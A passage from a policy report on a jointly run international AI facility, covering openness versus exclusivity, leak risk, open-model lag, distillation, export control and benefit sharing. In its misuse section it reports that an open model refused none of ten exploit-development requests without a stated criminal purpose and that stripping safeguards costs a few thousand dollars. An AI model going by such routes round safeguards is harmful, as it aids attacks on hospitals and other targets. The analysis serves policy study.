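The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. A scientist who studies Huntington's disease needs one particular gene, but a company that can't get one model can often use another. Closing a joint model would therefore probably do less damage than Celera's restrictions did, unless the model was far better than the alternatives. But a two-year restriction could matter more in AI, because AI models become outdated much faster than information about a gene.

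The evidence from mice also has little to do with companies. In the 2008 draft, 97.5 per cent of the papers that cited the mouse research had at least one author at a public institution. DuPont gave up less than it might seem, because the NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* still let it earn money from commercial uses. An AI company might accept a similar arrangement, in which university researchers could use its contribution freely and other companies had to pay.

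### Paying for openness

These studies measure what happened to genes and mice that already existed, so they can't show whether a company would have produced them without the prospect of exclusive rights. Murray and colleagues did find that scientists created as many new engineered mice after the agreements as before. But university scientists often made these mice with public money, and an AI company that has to earn back its investment might behave differently.

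Williams suggests another way to reward a company. A government could have bought Celera's rights for a lump sum and put the genes in the public domain at once. A joint facility could likewise buy a training method and publish it. The parties would have trouble agreeing on a price, because the facility couldn't judge the method without seeing it, and the company wouldn't want to reveal it before being paid. They could ask independent engineers to test the method in a small training run and tell the facility how much computing power it saved, but not how it worked.

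The facility could also sell early access. Drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for data they knew would soon be free. Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it". Celera's sales and SEMATECH's members-first rule suggest that a head start can be worth paying for even if everyone gets the results later. For AI, a six-month head start might attract paying companies and still leave the model useful when the facility published it.

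The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* would allow such a bargain. Companies that passed rigorous screening could help to fund the laboratory's basic research and build on it, and the participating governments and businesses would share the benefits. Elsewhere, the centre has proposed giving qualified firms the weights of some models in return for funding. This would probably attract companies that make their money from applications, because they need a good model more than they need exclusive access to it.

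The first contracts will be better evidence than any of these comparisons. If a company that earns its income from its own frontier models joined EFAI or a similar laboratory and contributed a method its rivals lacked, sceptics would have to explain its decision. It would matter whether the members could use that method to train another model without the company, and how much they had paid for it.

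The founding governments could also find out directly by asking companies to bid for the same training contract on two sets of terms, one in which the facility publishes the weights immediately and one in which the contractor has exclusive commercial use of them for a year. The difference between a company's two bids would show roughly how much it valued the year of exclusivity, and the governments could decide whether immediate publication was worth that much to them. They would also learn which companies would not bid on the open terms.

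## How far each choice would spread dangerous capability

The founders could use bids from companies to estimate how much money they would give up by publishing a model immediately, but not to predict who else would end up with it. If the facility published a model good at finding software flaws, hospitals could use it to protect their records, but ransomware gangs could also use it to break in. If the facility kept the model on its own computers, some of the capability would still spread through customers, departing staff and thieves.

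| What the facility does | What outsiders could get | What it can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes the weights | The model itself, if they have the computers to run it | Warn people and help them prepare |
| Publishes its methods | A cheaper or better way to train models of their own | The same |
| Gives the weights to licensees | The model itself, if any licensee leaks it | End licences and tighten security, until a leak |
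| Sells hosted access | Answers, and part of the capability through distillation | Block a customer or switch the model off |
| Releases nothing | Whatever staff or thieves take with them | Keep the rest secret |

A facility that announces a success but releases nothing else still shows its rivals that the result is possible and worth pursuing.

Hosted access does not prevent misuse. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Biz, mentions a lone hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. A company that hosts its model can at least close the account of someone who misuses it.

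### Leaked weights and leaked methods

Stolen weights are most valuable to groups and states that could not have built the model themselves, such as a criminal group or a small state. A company that already has a better model gains little from them.

A training method is useless to most criminals but valuable to anyone with a large data centre. Earlier this year the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a new way of passing information between a model's layers. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a model that used it matched a standard one with 20 per cent less training compute. A rival that adopts the method can train as if it had 25 per cent more chips. Savings from different methods can also multiply, so two that each save 20 per cent, and don't overlap, cut the compute needed to 64 per cent of the original amount.

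Stolen weights lose their value as better models appear, but a method may remain useful for several generations of models. A method can also weaken rules that limit training compute, such as the ceiling of 10²⁷ operations in MacAskill's draft treaty, because it can let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes a threshold of this type and calls for regular reviews for this reason.

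A common compromise is to publish the paper and withhold the model. This keeps the model from criminals, but it gives the most help to rival states and companies that train frontier models. A facility that feared those rivals more than criminals might do better to publish some weights and keep its best methods secret. It could not expect the methods to stay secret for long, though, because researchers change jobs and other laboratories may find the same methods independently.

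### More copies, more chances of a leak

Suppose each organisation that holds the weights has an independent probability *p* of leaking them in a given year. Each keeps them safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* organisations do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for *p* = 2 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

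| Holders | Chance of a leak within six months | Within one year | Within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| 30 | 26.1% | 45.5% | 95.2% |

There can be many more holders than members. If twelve states each received the weights and passed them on to three firms, there would be 48 holders and a 62 per cent chance of a leak within a year. But a leak does most of its damage while the model is better than anything people can download. If that lead lasts only six months, the first column matters more than the last.

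The risks would not be independent. If every holder ran the same server software, one flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case where either all of them leak or none does, the chance of a leak stays at 2 per cent however many holders there are. The formula then exaggerates the danger of sharing, because a second leak adds little harm to the first. But software that guards thirty copies is a more attractive target, so each holder's risk might rise above 2 per cent.

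Thieves also look for the weakest holder. Suppose nine holders each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of a leak and a tenth has a 20 per cent risk. The yearly chance of at least one leak is then about 27 per cent. Halving the risk at the nine careful holders lowers that chance only to about 24 per cent, while cutting the tenth holder's risk to 1 per cent lowers it to just under 10 per cent. Founders who want to share weights should therefore spend first on improving the least secure member's security, or give that member only hosted access until its security improves.

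Some leaks would also spread a model further than others. An intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, while an angry employee might post them publicly.

### How far ahead the closed models are

A leak or a release matters less if people can already download something nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. To calculate the 2026 lag, it found, for each day, the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag was six months when it instead required the open model to have the higher score.

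The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported longer lags. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model it tested in April, was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, released in June, with an OpenAI model from the previous December.

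The true gap may be larger than Epoch AI's figure. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which may make the models perform worse.

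The lag also depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in a test of coding the parts of a website that users see (the front end). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had reset the race overnight. But a week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked the model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

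For hacking in general, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. An analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model CAISI had tested.

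The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says nobody can still assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, which makes GLM, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is close to six months, and the more worrying change is that a model this far behind can now build complete attacks.

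### Evidence of misuse

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2's safeguards would stop someone from misusing it. The model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail it answered, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI left the model's safeguards in place for its tests. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

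There is less evidence about what criminals have done with open models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of computers that run them. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports their conclusion that hackers could easily take over such computers and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation. The study shows an opportunity for crime but doesn't measure how much took place.

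An attacker breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. It is hard to know whether the attacker would have failed without it. Risky Biz judges that open models can't run a whole campaign on request but do help experts find flaws and work faster. That limit may not last. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

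Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. UK AISI's safety researchers need open weights for some of their work, yet the institute calls the risk of publishing models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible".

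### Copying a model through its answers

Hosted access keeps the weights on the host's servers but still allows distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials warned that some distillation of US models could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms.

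People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

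The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi's weak hacking results support the accusation. But one would expect the same results if Moonshot had focused on other skills, so they don't show whether the accusation is true.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. They can do so openly because the Chinese developers published the weights.

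A fairly small set of one model's answers can be enough to improve another model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. A joint facility that sold access to its model could at least watch for customers collecting answers this way. If it gave its members the weights, they could generate as many answers as they liked on their own computers, where the facility could not monitor them.

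### Export control and a mixed staff

US export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses exclude "published" information and "fundamental research", according to Lawfare. The stricter controls on military technology exclude information in the public domain. A company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally don't qualify for these exclusions.

The Biden administration took the same approach to AI models in January 2025. Its rule controlled exports of certain closed weights but exempted weights that anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration later said it would not enforce the rule, but it used other export powers for its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

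A facility may therefore need permission to give its weights to nine allied governments but not to give them to the whole world. This seems backwards if the aim is to limit danger. It is partly because the government can't recall information that everyone already has. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

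The difference would affect a facility's daily work, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even if both are in the same room in Boston. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the June order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees.

Suppose an American, a German and a Japanese researcher in Boston are developing a training method that they intend to publish. They can normally discuss it freely because fundamental research is exempt from licensing, and a short delay to apply for a patent doesn't change that. They generally lose the exemption if they accept a security restriction on publication. They then need a licence if the government controls that type of technology, and the German and Japanese researchers may have to stop work until it is granted. A facility that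 expects to keep some results secret should therefore get licences for its staff before the project begins.

Moving the laboratory abroad would reduce this problem but might not remove it, since American rules can still apply to American technology in other countries. Transfers within the EU mostly need no licence, so EFAI's members could share technology with each other more easily than a partnership of Canada, Germany and Japan could.

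Hosting a model does not avoid export control. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that foreign users of a hosted American model get access to it, but its weights never leave the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. According to Just Security, the answers may also contain information that the government controls, whether or not it controls the weights. A facility whose main computers were in the United States could lose its foreign customers overnight, before these legal questions were settled.

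Encryption may help members that want their own copies. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that sending properly encrypted technology abroad doesn't count as an export until the sender gives a foreign person the means to read it. This rule has conditions, including a ban on storing the technology in certain countries. A facility that divided the key among its founders, as MacAskill proposes, could probably place encrypted copies in each country in advance, but it might still need a licence before anyone used the key.

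### What publication would add

The current lag between the best open models and the leader allows a rough test of the argument that publishing one more model adds little danger. If that lag is six months and the facility is a year behind the leader, as a new European laboratory might be, publishing its model gives attackers nothing new. If the facility is only two months behind, publication gives everyone the capability about four months earlier than they would otherwise have it. If the facility is three months ahead of everyone else, they get it about nine months earlier.

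If the joint project were at the frontier, its founders could not use the current lag of open models behind closed ones to justify publishing. That lag exists because the leading developers keep their weights private. If the project published its models, it would eliminate the lag for as long as it stayed ahead, and other developers would build their next models from the published ones.

The supply of open models could also shrink. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press developers not to publish models that approach dangerous levels, which would let the gap grow. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models too. If both governments restricted access, a joint facility that kept publishing might become the main source of dangerous capability for people who can't build it themselves, and of good models for countries that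 can't afford their own.

A delay of a few months can be valuable if people use the time, but otherwise it only postpones the problem. Risky Biz, by contrast, sees progress in open models as a reason to stop arguing about access to Mythos. UK AISI describes open models' lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Epoch AI's October work shows why they need it. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A facility that withheld a similar model could spend the months helping software makers find and repair flaws.

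Supporters of openness also say that if a model is withheld, people will use someone else's. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open releases would lead people to use Chinese models without slowing China's progress. A joint facility that stopped publishing might have the same effect. This is a strong argument for publishing ordinary models, but a weaker one for publishing a model that has no open equivalent.

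Stauffacher adds a diplomatic reason for sharing less dangerous models. Most states can't build frontier models, and he doubts that they will accept binding rules on extreme risks unless the same deal gives them access to AI. He wants development banks to fund open models as public goods, and binding rules to cover only the most capable systems.

Abecassis and colleagues think that joint development encourages the spread of technology anyway, and they count this as a benefit. A single state can keep a model to itself for economic or security reasons without much internal opposition. Members of a joint project have different strategic interests, so it is harder for them to keep withholding a model from everyone else. One member may want its universities to have the model, for example, and another may want to sell it.

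The same disagreements could make it harder to withhold the few results that most members consider dangerous, especially if every member had its own usable copy of the weights. Any member could then publish the weights, whatever the others had decided.

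## What contributors are owed

After members agree on which results are too dangerous to share, they still have to divide the rest. A government that pays half the cost may expect more than one that pays a fiftieth, and a country that provides its hospital records may expect something in return even if it pays nothing. The founders also have to decide what a member keeps if it leaves.

### Equal rights or rights by payment

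CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the council. ITER's members get equal licences, although the EU pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 per cent.

Equal rights avoid disputes over what each contribution is worth, and giving a small member a full licence takes nothing from the large ones except their advantage over it. But because members get the same rights whatever they pay, each has a reason to pay as little as possible, and the largest payer may decide to build its own model instead. CERN sets contributions by formula, so its members can't choose to pay less.

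Large contributors tend to prefer rights in proportion to payment. Abecassis and colleagues suggest this approach as one option for licences, and MacAskill would divide most of his project's profits this way. The rule works best for limited resources such as computing time. The countries that jointly paid for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, get computing hours in proportion to their contributions. A joint AI facility could give every member the same model and divide the hours for running it according to payment.

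Rights proportional to contributions reward contributions that have a clear price. Poor countries may stay away if a small payment buys only a small right. Countries that would send good researchers may also stay away, because the researchers' salaries are a poor measure of what their ideas are worth.

### Contracts for each member's firms

ESA returns much of its members' money as contracts for their firms. It checks that this "geographic return" is fair by dividing each country's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions. A country that pays 10 per cent of the budget and whose firms win 8 per cent of the work has a "return coefficient" of 0.8, and ESA tries to keep every member close to 1. It gives more weight to technically interesting work, so that it can't make up a country's share with routine work such as building fences and car parks.

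Smaller members defend the rule because it helps them build a space industry they would otherwise lack. Finance ministries also find it easier to pay for a project that creates jobs at home. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that ESA phase out geographic return, partly because it spreads work across too many firms. Under CERN's milder version, a firm from a country that has won little work can win a contract by matching the lowest bid, provided its original bid was within 20 per cent of it.

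A joint AI facility would probably spend much of its budget on chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese one makes. If it spent €60 million of every €100 million this way, its members' firms could compete for only the remaining €40 million. ESA's coefficient compares members only with each other, so every member could have a perfect score of 1 while most of the money went to firms outside the membership.

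Contracts also last only as long as the work. A Polish company that built the facility's cooling system would earn a profit, but Polish hospitals would still need a licence to use the model. Geographic return can therefore supplement rights in the model but can't replace them, and it offers little to countries whose firms can't compete for the work.

### What each partner adds

Members could instead be paid according to the value they add to the project by joining. Suppose A brings computing power, B money and C data, and each contribution costs 40. Together they produce a model worth 120. A could produce something worth 60 with just B or just C. No other combination produces anything.

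If the partners divide the value in proportion to what they spent, each gets 40. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed instead imagining that the partners join one at a time and crediting each with the value it adds when it joins. That value depends on the order in which they join, so he took the average over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
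| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A gets twice as much as B or C, although each spent 40, because nobody can train a model without A's computers. B and C get only 30 each. If they knew this in advance, they would refuse to join, and A would get nothing either.

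But the calculation leaves out costs. Any pair would have to spend 80 to produce 60, so no pair would go ahead without the third partner. Before anyone has spent anything, all three partners are equally necessary, and applying Shapley's method to the value after costs gives each 40. A gains its advantage only after B and C have spent their money, when it can threaten to switch off the computers. B and C should therefore agree on the division before they pay.

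Dividing by cost is also less likely to drive A away than it might seem. A and B together get 80 under that rule but would have only 60 if they pushed C out. A would gain by leaving only if someone outside the project offered more than 40 for its computing power, which could well happen. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Belfield adds that many steps in the AI supply chain are each carried out by only one to three companies.

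A's position would be much weaker if a second partner offered the same computing power. The Shapley value would then be 20 for each of the two suppliers and 40 for each of B and C. A would have good reason to oppose the newcomer, even though a second supplier would protect the project if A left.

In 2019, the computer scientists Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed using Shapley's method to value training data. The method has some appealing properties, such as giving nothing to a contributor that adds nothing and equal amounts to two that add the same. But an exact calculation would require training a model on every combination of members' data, and 20 members can form more than a million combinations, which makes this impractical for a frontier model. Researchers could use small models to estimate what each member's data adds, though a member that received a low estimate would probably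 dispute it.

| Rule | What it rewards | Whom it may drive away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rights | Joining | The largest payers |
| Rights by payment | Money, and anything with a clear price | Poor countries, and those that mainly offer data or talent |
| Geographic return | Having firms that can win the work | Countries without such firms |
| Rights by added value | Contributions that are hard to replace | Members whose contributions are easy to replace |

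### Virus samples for vaccines

A country that pays nothing gets little under these rules unless the members agree to count its data as a contribution. Health officials have dealt with a similar problem for almost 20 years, because new flu viruses often appear in countries that make little vaccine.

In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization's network of laboratories. According to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*, it wanted attention to patents and a legally binding agreement on benefits before it would share them. An Australian company had developed a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia had no assurance that it could afford the vaccine. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

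Under the framework, countries share samples with the network, and companies outside the network sign a contract with the WHO to get them. The WHO's standard contract, *SMTA 2*, requires makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list. One is to donate at least 10 per cent of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes another, which is to reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies can also license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

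Companies that use the network also pay the WHO every year. The WHO spends this money on preparing low-capacity countries for a pandemic, according to *pip framework*, a summary from Wageningen University & Research. *COVID-19*, an article about the WHO's role in controlling pandemics, reports that the contributions had reached $198 million by 2020.

The yearly payments are probably the most reliable part of the bargain, because poor countries don't have to wait for a pandemic to receive them. Vaccines are less certain. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* cites a 2019 article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, a health policy journal, which concluded that during a flu pandemic the framework would probably secure the samples but was highly unlikely to secure the promised benefits. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether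 the WHO has as much bargaining power as the negotiators expected. Governments could also restrict vaccine exports, as India and the EU did during the covid pandemic, including exports of some vaccines that companies had promised to other countries.

The framework also has a gap that matters for AI. *Navigating the policy landscape* points out that the framework doesn't count genetic sequences as biological materials, so they aren't covered by the same contracts as samples. A company that can make what it needs from a published sequence may never have to sign such a contract. Similarly, a hospital network might give its patient records to a joint AI facility under a contract that promises the network a share of the benefits. If a company then distilled the facility's model, it would benefit from the records without having agreed to those terms.

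### The talks on a wider bargain

The WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Article 12, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), covers genetic sequences as well as samples, and puts the sharing of both "on an equal footing" with the sharing of benefits. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO. They would have to donate at least 10 per cent of production, counting towards the 20 per cent.

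The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need, so a country that supplied the first sample would have no stronger claim than one that supplied nothing. This looks more like mutual insurance than payment for a contribution. The same arrangement could suit countries that supply training data, because it is hard to tell in advance whose data will matter.

The members left the details to an annex, which they must adopt before they can open the Agreement for signature. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that they ran out of time in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In November they reaffirmed their aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

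The main proposals differ over who controls the samples and data. The Africa Group wants the countries that provide them to keep control, and would give users access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access. Both proposals include legally binding contracts, but negotiators disagree about when the obligations should begin.

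In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would attach enforceable obligations to a pathogen from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that obligations in the earliest stages of research could slow it down, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that developing countries again united behind binding contracts with drug companies when talks resumed in September. Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the week ended without consensus, though delegations saw some convergence.

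In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) thinks making access conditional on benefits gives the supplying countries little leverage, because companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere. He also argues that tracking who used which sample may be impractical, and that the conditions would hinder scientists. He would instead enforce the duty to share benefits when a company applies to sell its product, since governments have real power over manufacturers at that point.

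This would probably be easier to enforce for AI too. A government couldn't easily prove that a model had learned from its citizens' medical records, but it could see who was selling a medical model to its hospitals. However, the countries with the most valuable markets are mostly rich, so a company might not care much if Malawi threatened to keep it out. Love's approach would help poor countries most if they acted together, or if the EU made sharing with them a condition of selling in Europe.

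### Limited exclusivity in farm research

CGIAR, a network of publicly funded research centres, develops crops and farming methods for poorer countries. Its centres normally make their results widely available. But a seed company may refuse to test and market a new maize variety if its competitors can sell the same seed the following year.

CGIAR's 2012 rules on intellectual assets let a centre give a company exclusive commercial rights only if exclusivity is necessary to improve the product or get it to more of the people it is meant to help. The exclusivity must also be as limited as possible in duration, territory or field of use. Public researchers everywhere must still be able to use the product for non-commercial research, and any country can use it during a food emergency.

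A joint AI facility could use similar terms for the drug its chemist found in the earlier example. One company would get exclusive rights to sell the drug for long enough to pay for clinical trials. Universities could keep studying the molecule, and governments could have it made during an epidemic. ITER's terms would not allow this arrangement. Members whose firms did not win the licence would have to settle for the chance that their firms would win the next one.

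Much of the plant material in CGIAR's collections falls under an international treaty on crop genetics. *Potential International Approaches to Ownership/Control of Human Genetic Resources* describes the treaty's shared pool of food and forage crops, which became operational in 2007. Plant breeders can take material from the pool under a standard contract. If they sell a new variety and prevent others from using it for further research and breeding, they must pay a percentage of their sales into a common fund. Payment is voluntary if they allow those uses.

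This rule is attractive to companies that build on a joint AI model because it lets them choose between sharing their improvements and paying, but it may not raise much money soon. The fund received its first payment from sales of new varieties only in 2018, when a Dutch vegetable seed company paid about $119,000. An AI facility might wait less time, since breeding a new variety takes many years, but it should not count on such payments to cover its costs.

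### Sharing with countries that pay nothing

Countries can also have a claim because of the risks AI poses to them and the opportunities they give up. A leaked model could be used against hospitals anywhere. A country would give up the chance to develop its own large models if it promised not to train them without permission, as MacAskill's treaty would require of members. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that automation could also erode the advantage many poorer countries have in labour-intensive industries.

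They set out three things that richer countries and AI companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Computing power and training for local engineers could let a country develop models in its own languages and depend less on foreign suppliers. Access to a finished model helps sooner and spares the country the cost of research. Money is the most flexible, because a government can spend it on electricity or schools if it needs those more than AI.

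Dennis and colleagues also describe data trusts, which would license data to developers and receive a percentage of the revenue from the resulting models. This comes closest among their suggestions to paying people for what they contributed. A joint facility could pay the trust a minimum sum for the data and then a share of any revenue, so contributors would be paid even if the facility published the model and earned nothing from it.

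People in the poorest countries would need subsidies to get access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. A facility could charge less there, but customers in rich countries might pretend to be in poor ones. About a third of the world's population also lacked reliable internet access, so many people would be unable to use even a free model.

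Sharing can also do harm. Dennis and colleagues note that technology that narrows the gap for a country behind in AI may encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. They also worry that a country could come to rely on benefits that a leading AI state later withdraws, or that the sharing agreement could forbid it to develop competing models. They suggest that commitments will probably need a way to hold the provider to account. For example, the facility could put several years' support into a fund that it couldn't easily take back.

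Governments might agree to share benefits for selfish reasons. Dennis and colleagues mention that sharing could persuade countries to accept safety standards, or help the United States and China win allies and customers. These motives make sharing more likely, but they also mean the countries with the least to offer in return might get the least.

### Joining late

A country that can join at any time for the same fee has good reason to wait to see whether the project works. CERN's convention therefore requires new members to make a special contribution towards what the others have already spent building the laboratory. The money reduces the existing members' payments.

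An AI facility should probably charge new members for less of its past spending than CERN does, because CERN still uses tunnels it dug decades ago, while an AI model may be obsolete within two years. If the members had spent €10 billion, of which €3 billion went on models and computers still in use, a newcomer could fairly object to paying a share of the full amount. The founders could charge it a share of the €3 billion, perhaps with a premium for the risk they took when nobody knew whether the project would succeed.

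They might waive the fee for a country that brought something scarce, or for a poor one. But existing members shouldn't decide this one by one, because each may want to keep out a country whose contribution would compete with its own, as A would in the Shapley example. A fixed formula and a majority vote would make it harder to exclude such countries.

### Leaving and being shut out

ITER's members agreed to stay for at least ten years, and any that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. Without such a rule, the first member to leave would make the project more expensive for the rest, who might then leave too.

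A member that leaves a joint programme can lose its role in work it helped to fund, as Britain did when it left the EU. Britain had paid about 12 per cent of the cost of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and its firms had built important parts of the satellites. Galileo broadcasts an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one, intended mainly for governments, that is harder to jam. In 2018 the European Commission said that British firms could no longer take part in the most sensitive work on the encrypted service. The security rules that kept non-members out were ones Britain had supported as a member. Britain announced that its armed forces would not rely on Galileo and planned its own system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but abandoned the plan in 2020.

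British phones still use the open signal. Similarly, an AI facility that published some models and hosted others could cut off a former member's access to the hosted models, but the former member could keep using the published ones like everyone else. Its past payments would not entitle it to more unless the founders had agreed otherwise.

A facility may also end a partnership itself. Russia was never a member of CERN, but its institutes had worked there for decades under cooperation agreements. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council decided not to renew the agreements, and they ended on 30 November 2024. The decision affected about 500 scientists with ties to Russian institutes, although some had moved to institutes elsewhere and could continue working at CERN. CERN kept a separate agreement with the international laboratory in Dubna.

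CERN could stop working with Russian institutes, but it could not undo what they had contributed or learned. One of its largest detectors still contains brass from old Russian navy shell casings, and physicists in Moscow can read CERN's papers as easily as anyone else. For months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some of the collaborations held back the author lists of their papers because some members objected to appearing alongside Russian institutes. They later agreed to list the scientists without naming the institutes.

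Founders of an AI facility should treat withdrawal differently from misconduct. A member that leaves after giving proper notice could keep its research licence, and keep hosted access for two years while it finds another supplier. A member that attacked another member, or gave the weights to someone else, could lose access at once. Expulsion should require a large majority, with the accused member not voting, so that one or two powerful states couldn't threaten to cut off the rest.

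### Closing or selling the facility

Under CERN's convention, the countries that are members when the organisation is dissolved share any surplus in proportion to what they have paid since joining, so a country that left the year before gets nothing. That is a reasonable way to divide money, but the members of an AI facility could each take a complete copy of the model. They would have to decide whether every member should have one, and who would then be responsible for keeping it safe.

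In July 2001 Intelsat's members turned their business into a company, transferring the satellites to it and receiving shares in proportion to their investments. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving all parts of the world. Some poor countries that depended on Intelsat got contracts that protected their capacity and prices for 12 years. In 2005 a group of private equity firms bought the company for about $3 billion and took on its debts.

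The members got money for their shares, and the poorest customers got some protection. But a government that had joined to have a say in a global network became a customer of a private firm. The founders of an AI facility might want to rule out a sale, or allow one only if the buyer honoured every member's licence and any restrictions on dangerous models. They could also have the facility publish its harmless models before any sale.

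### Licences and copies

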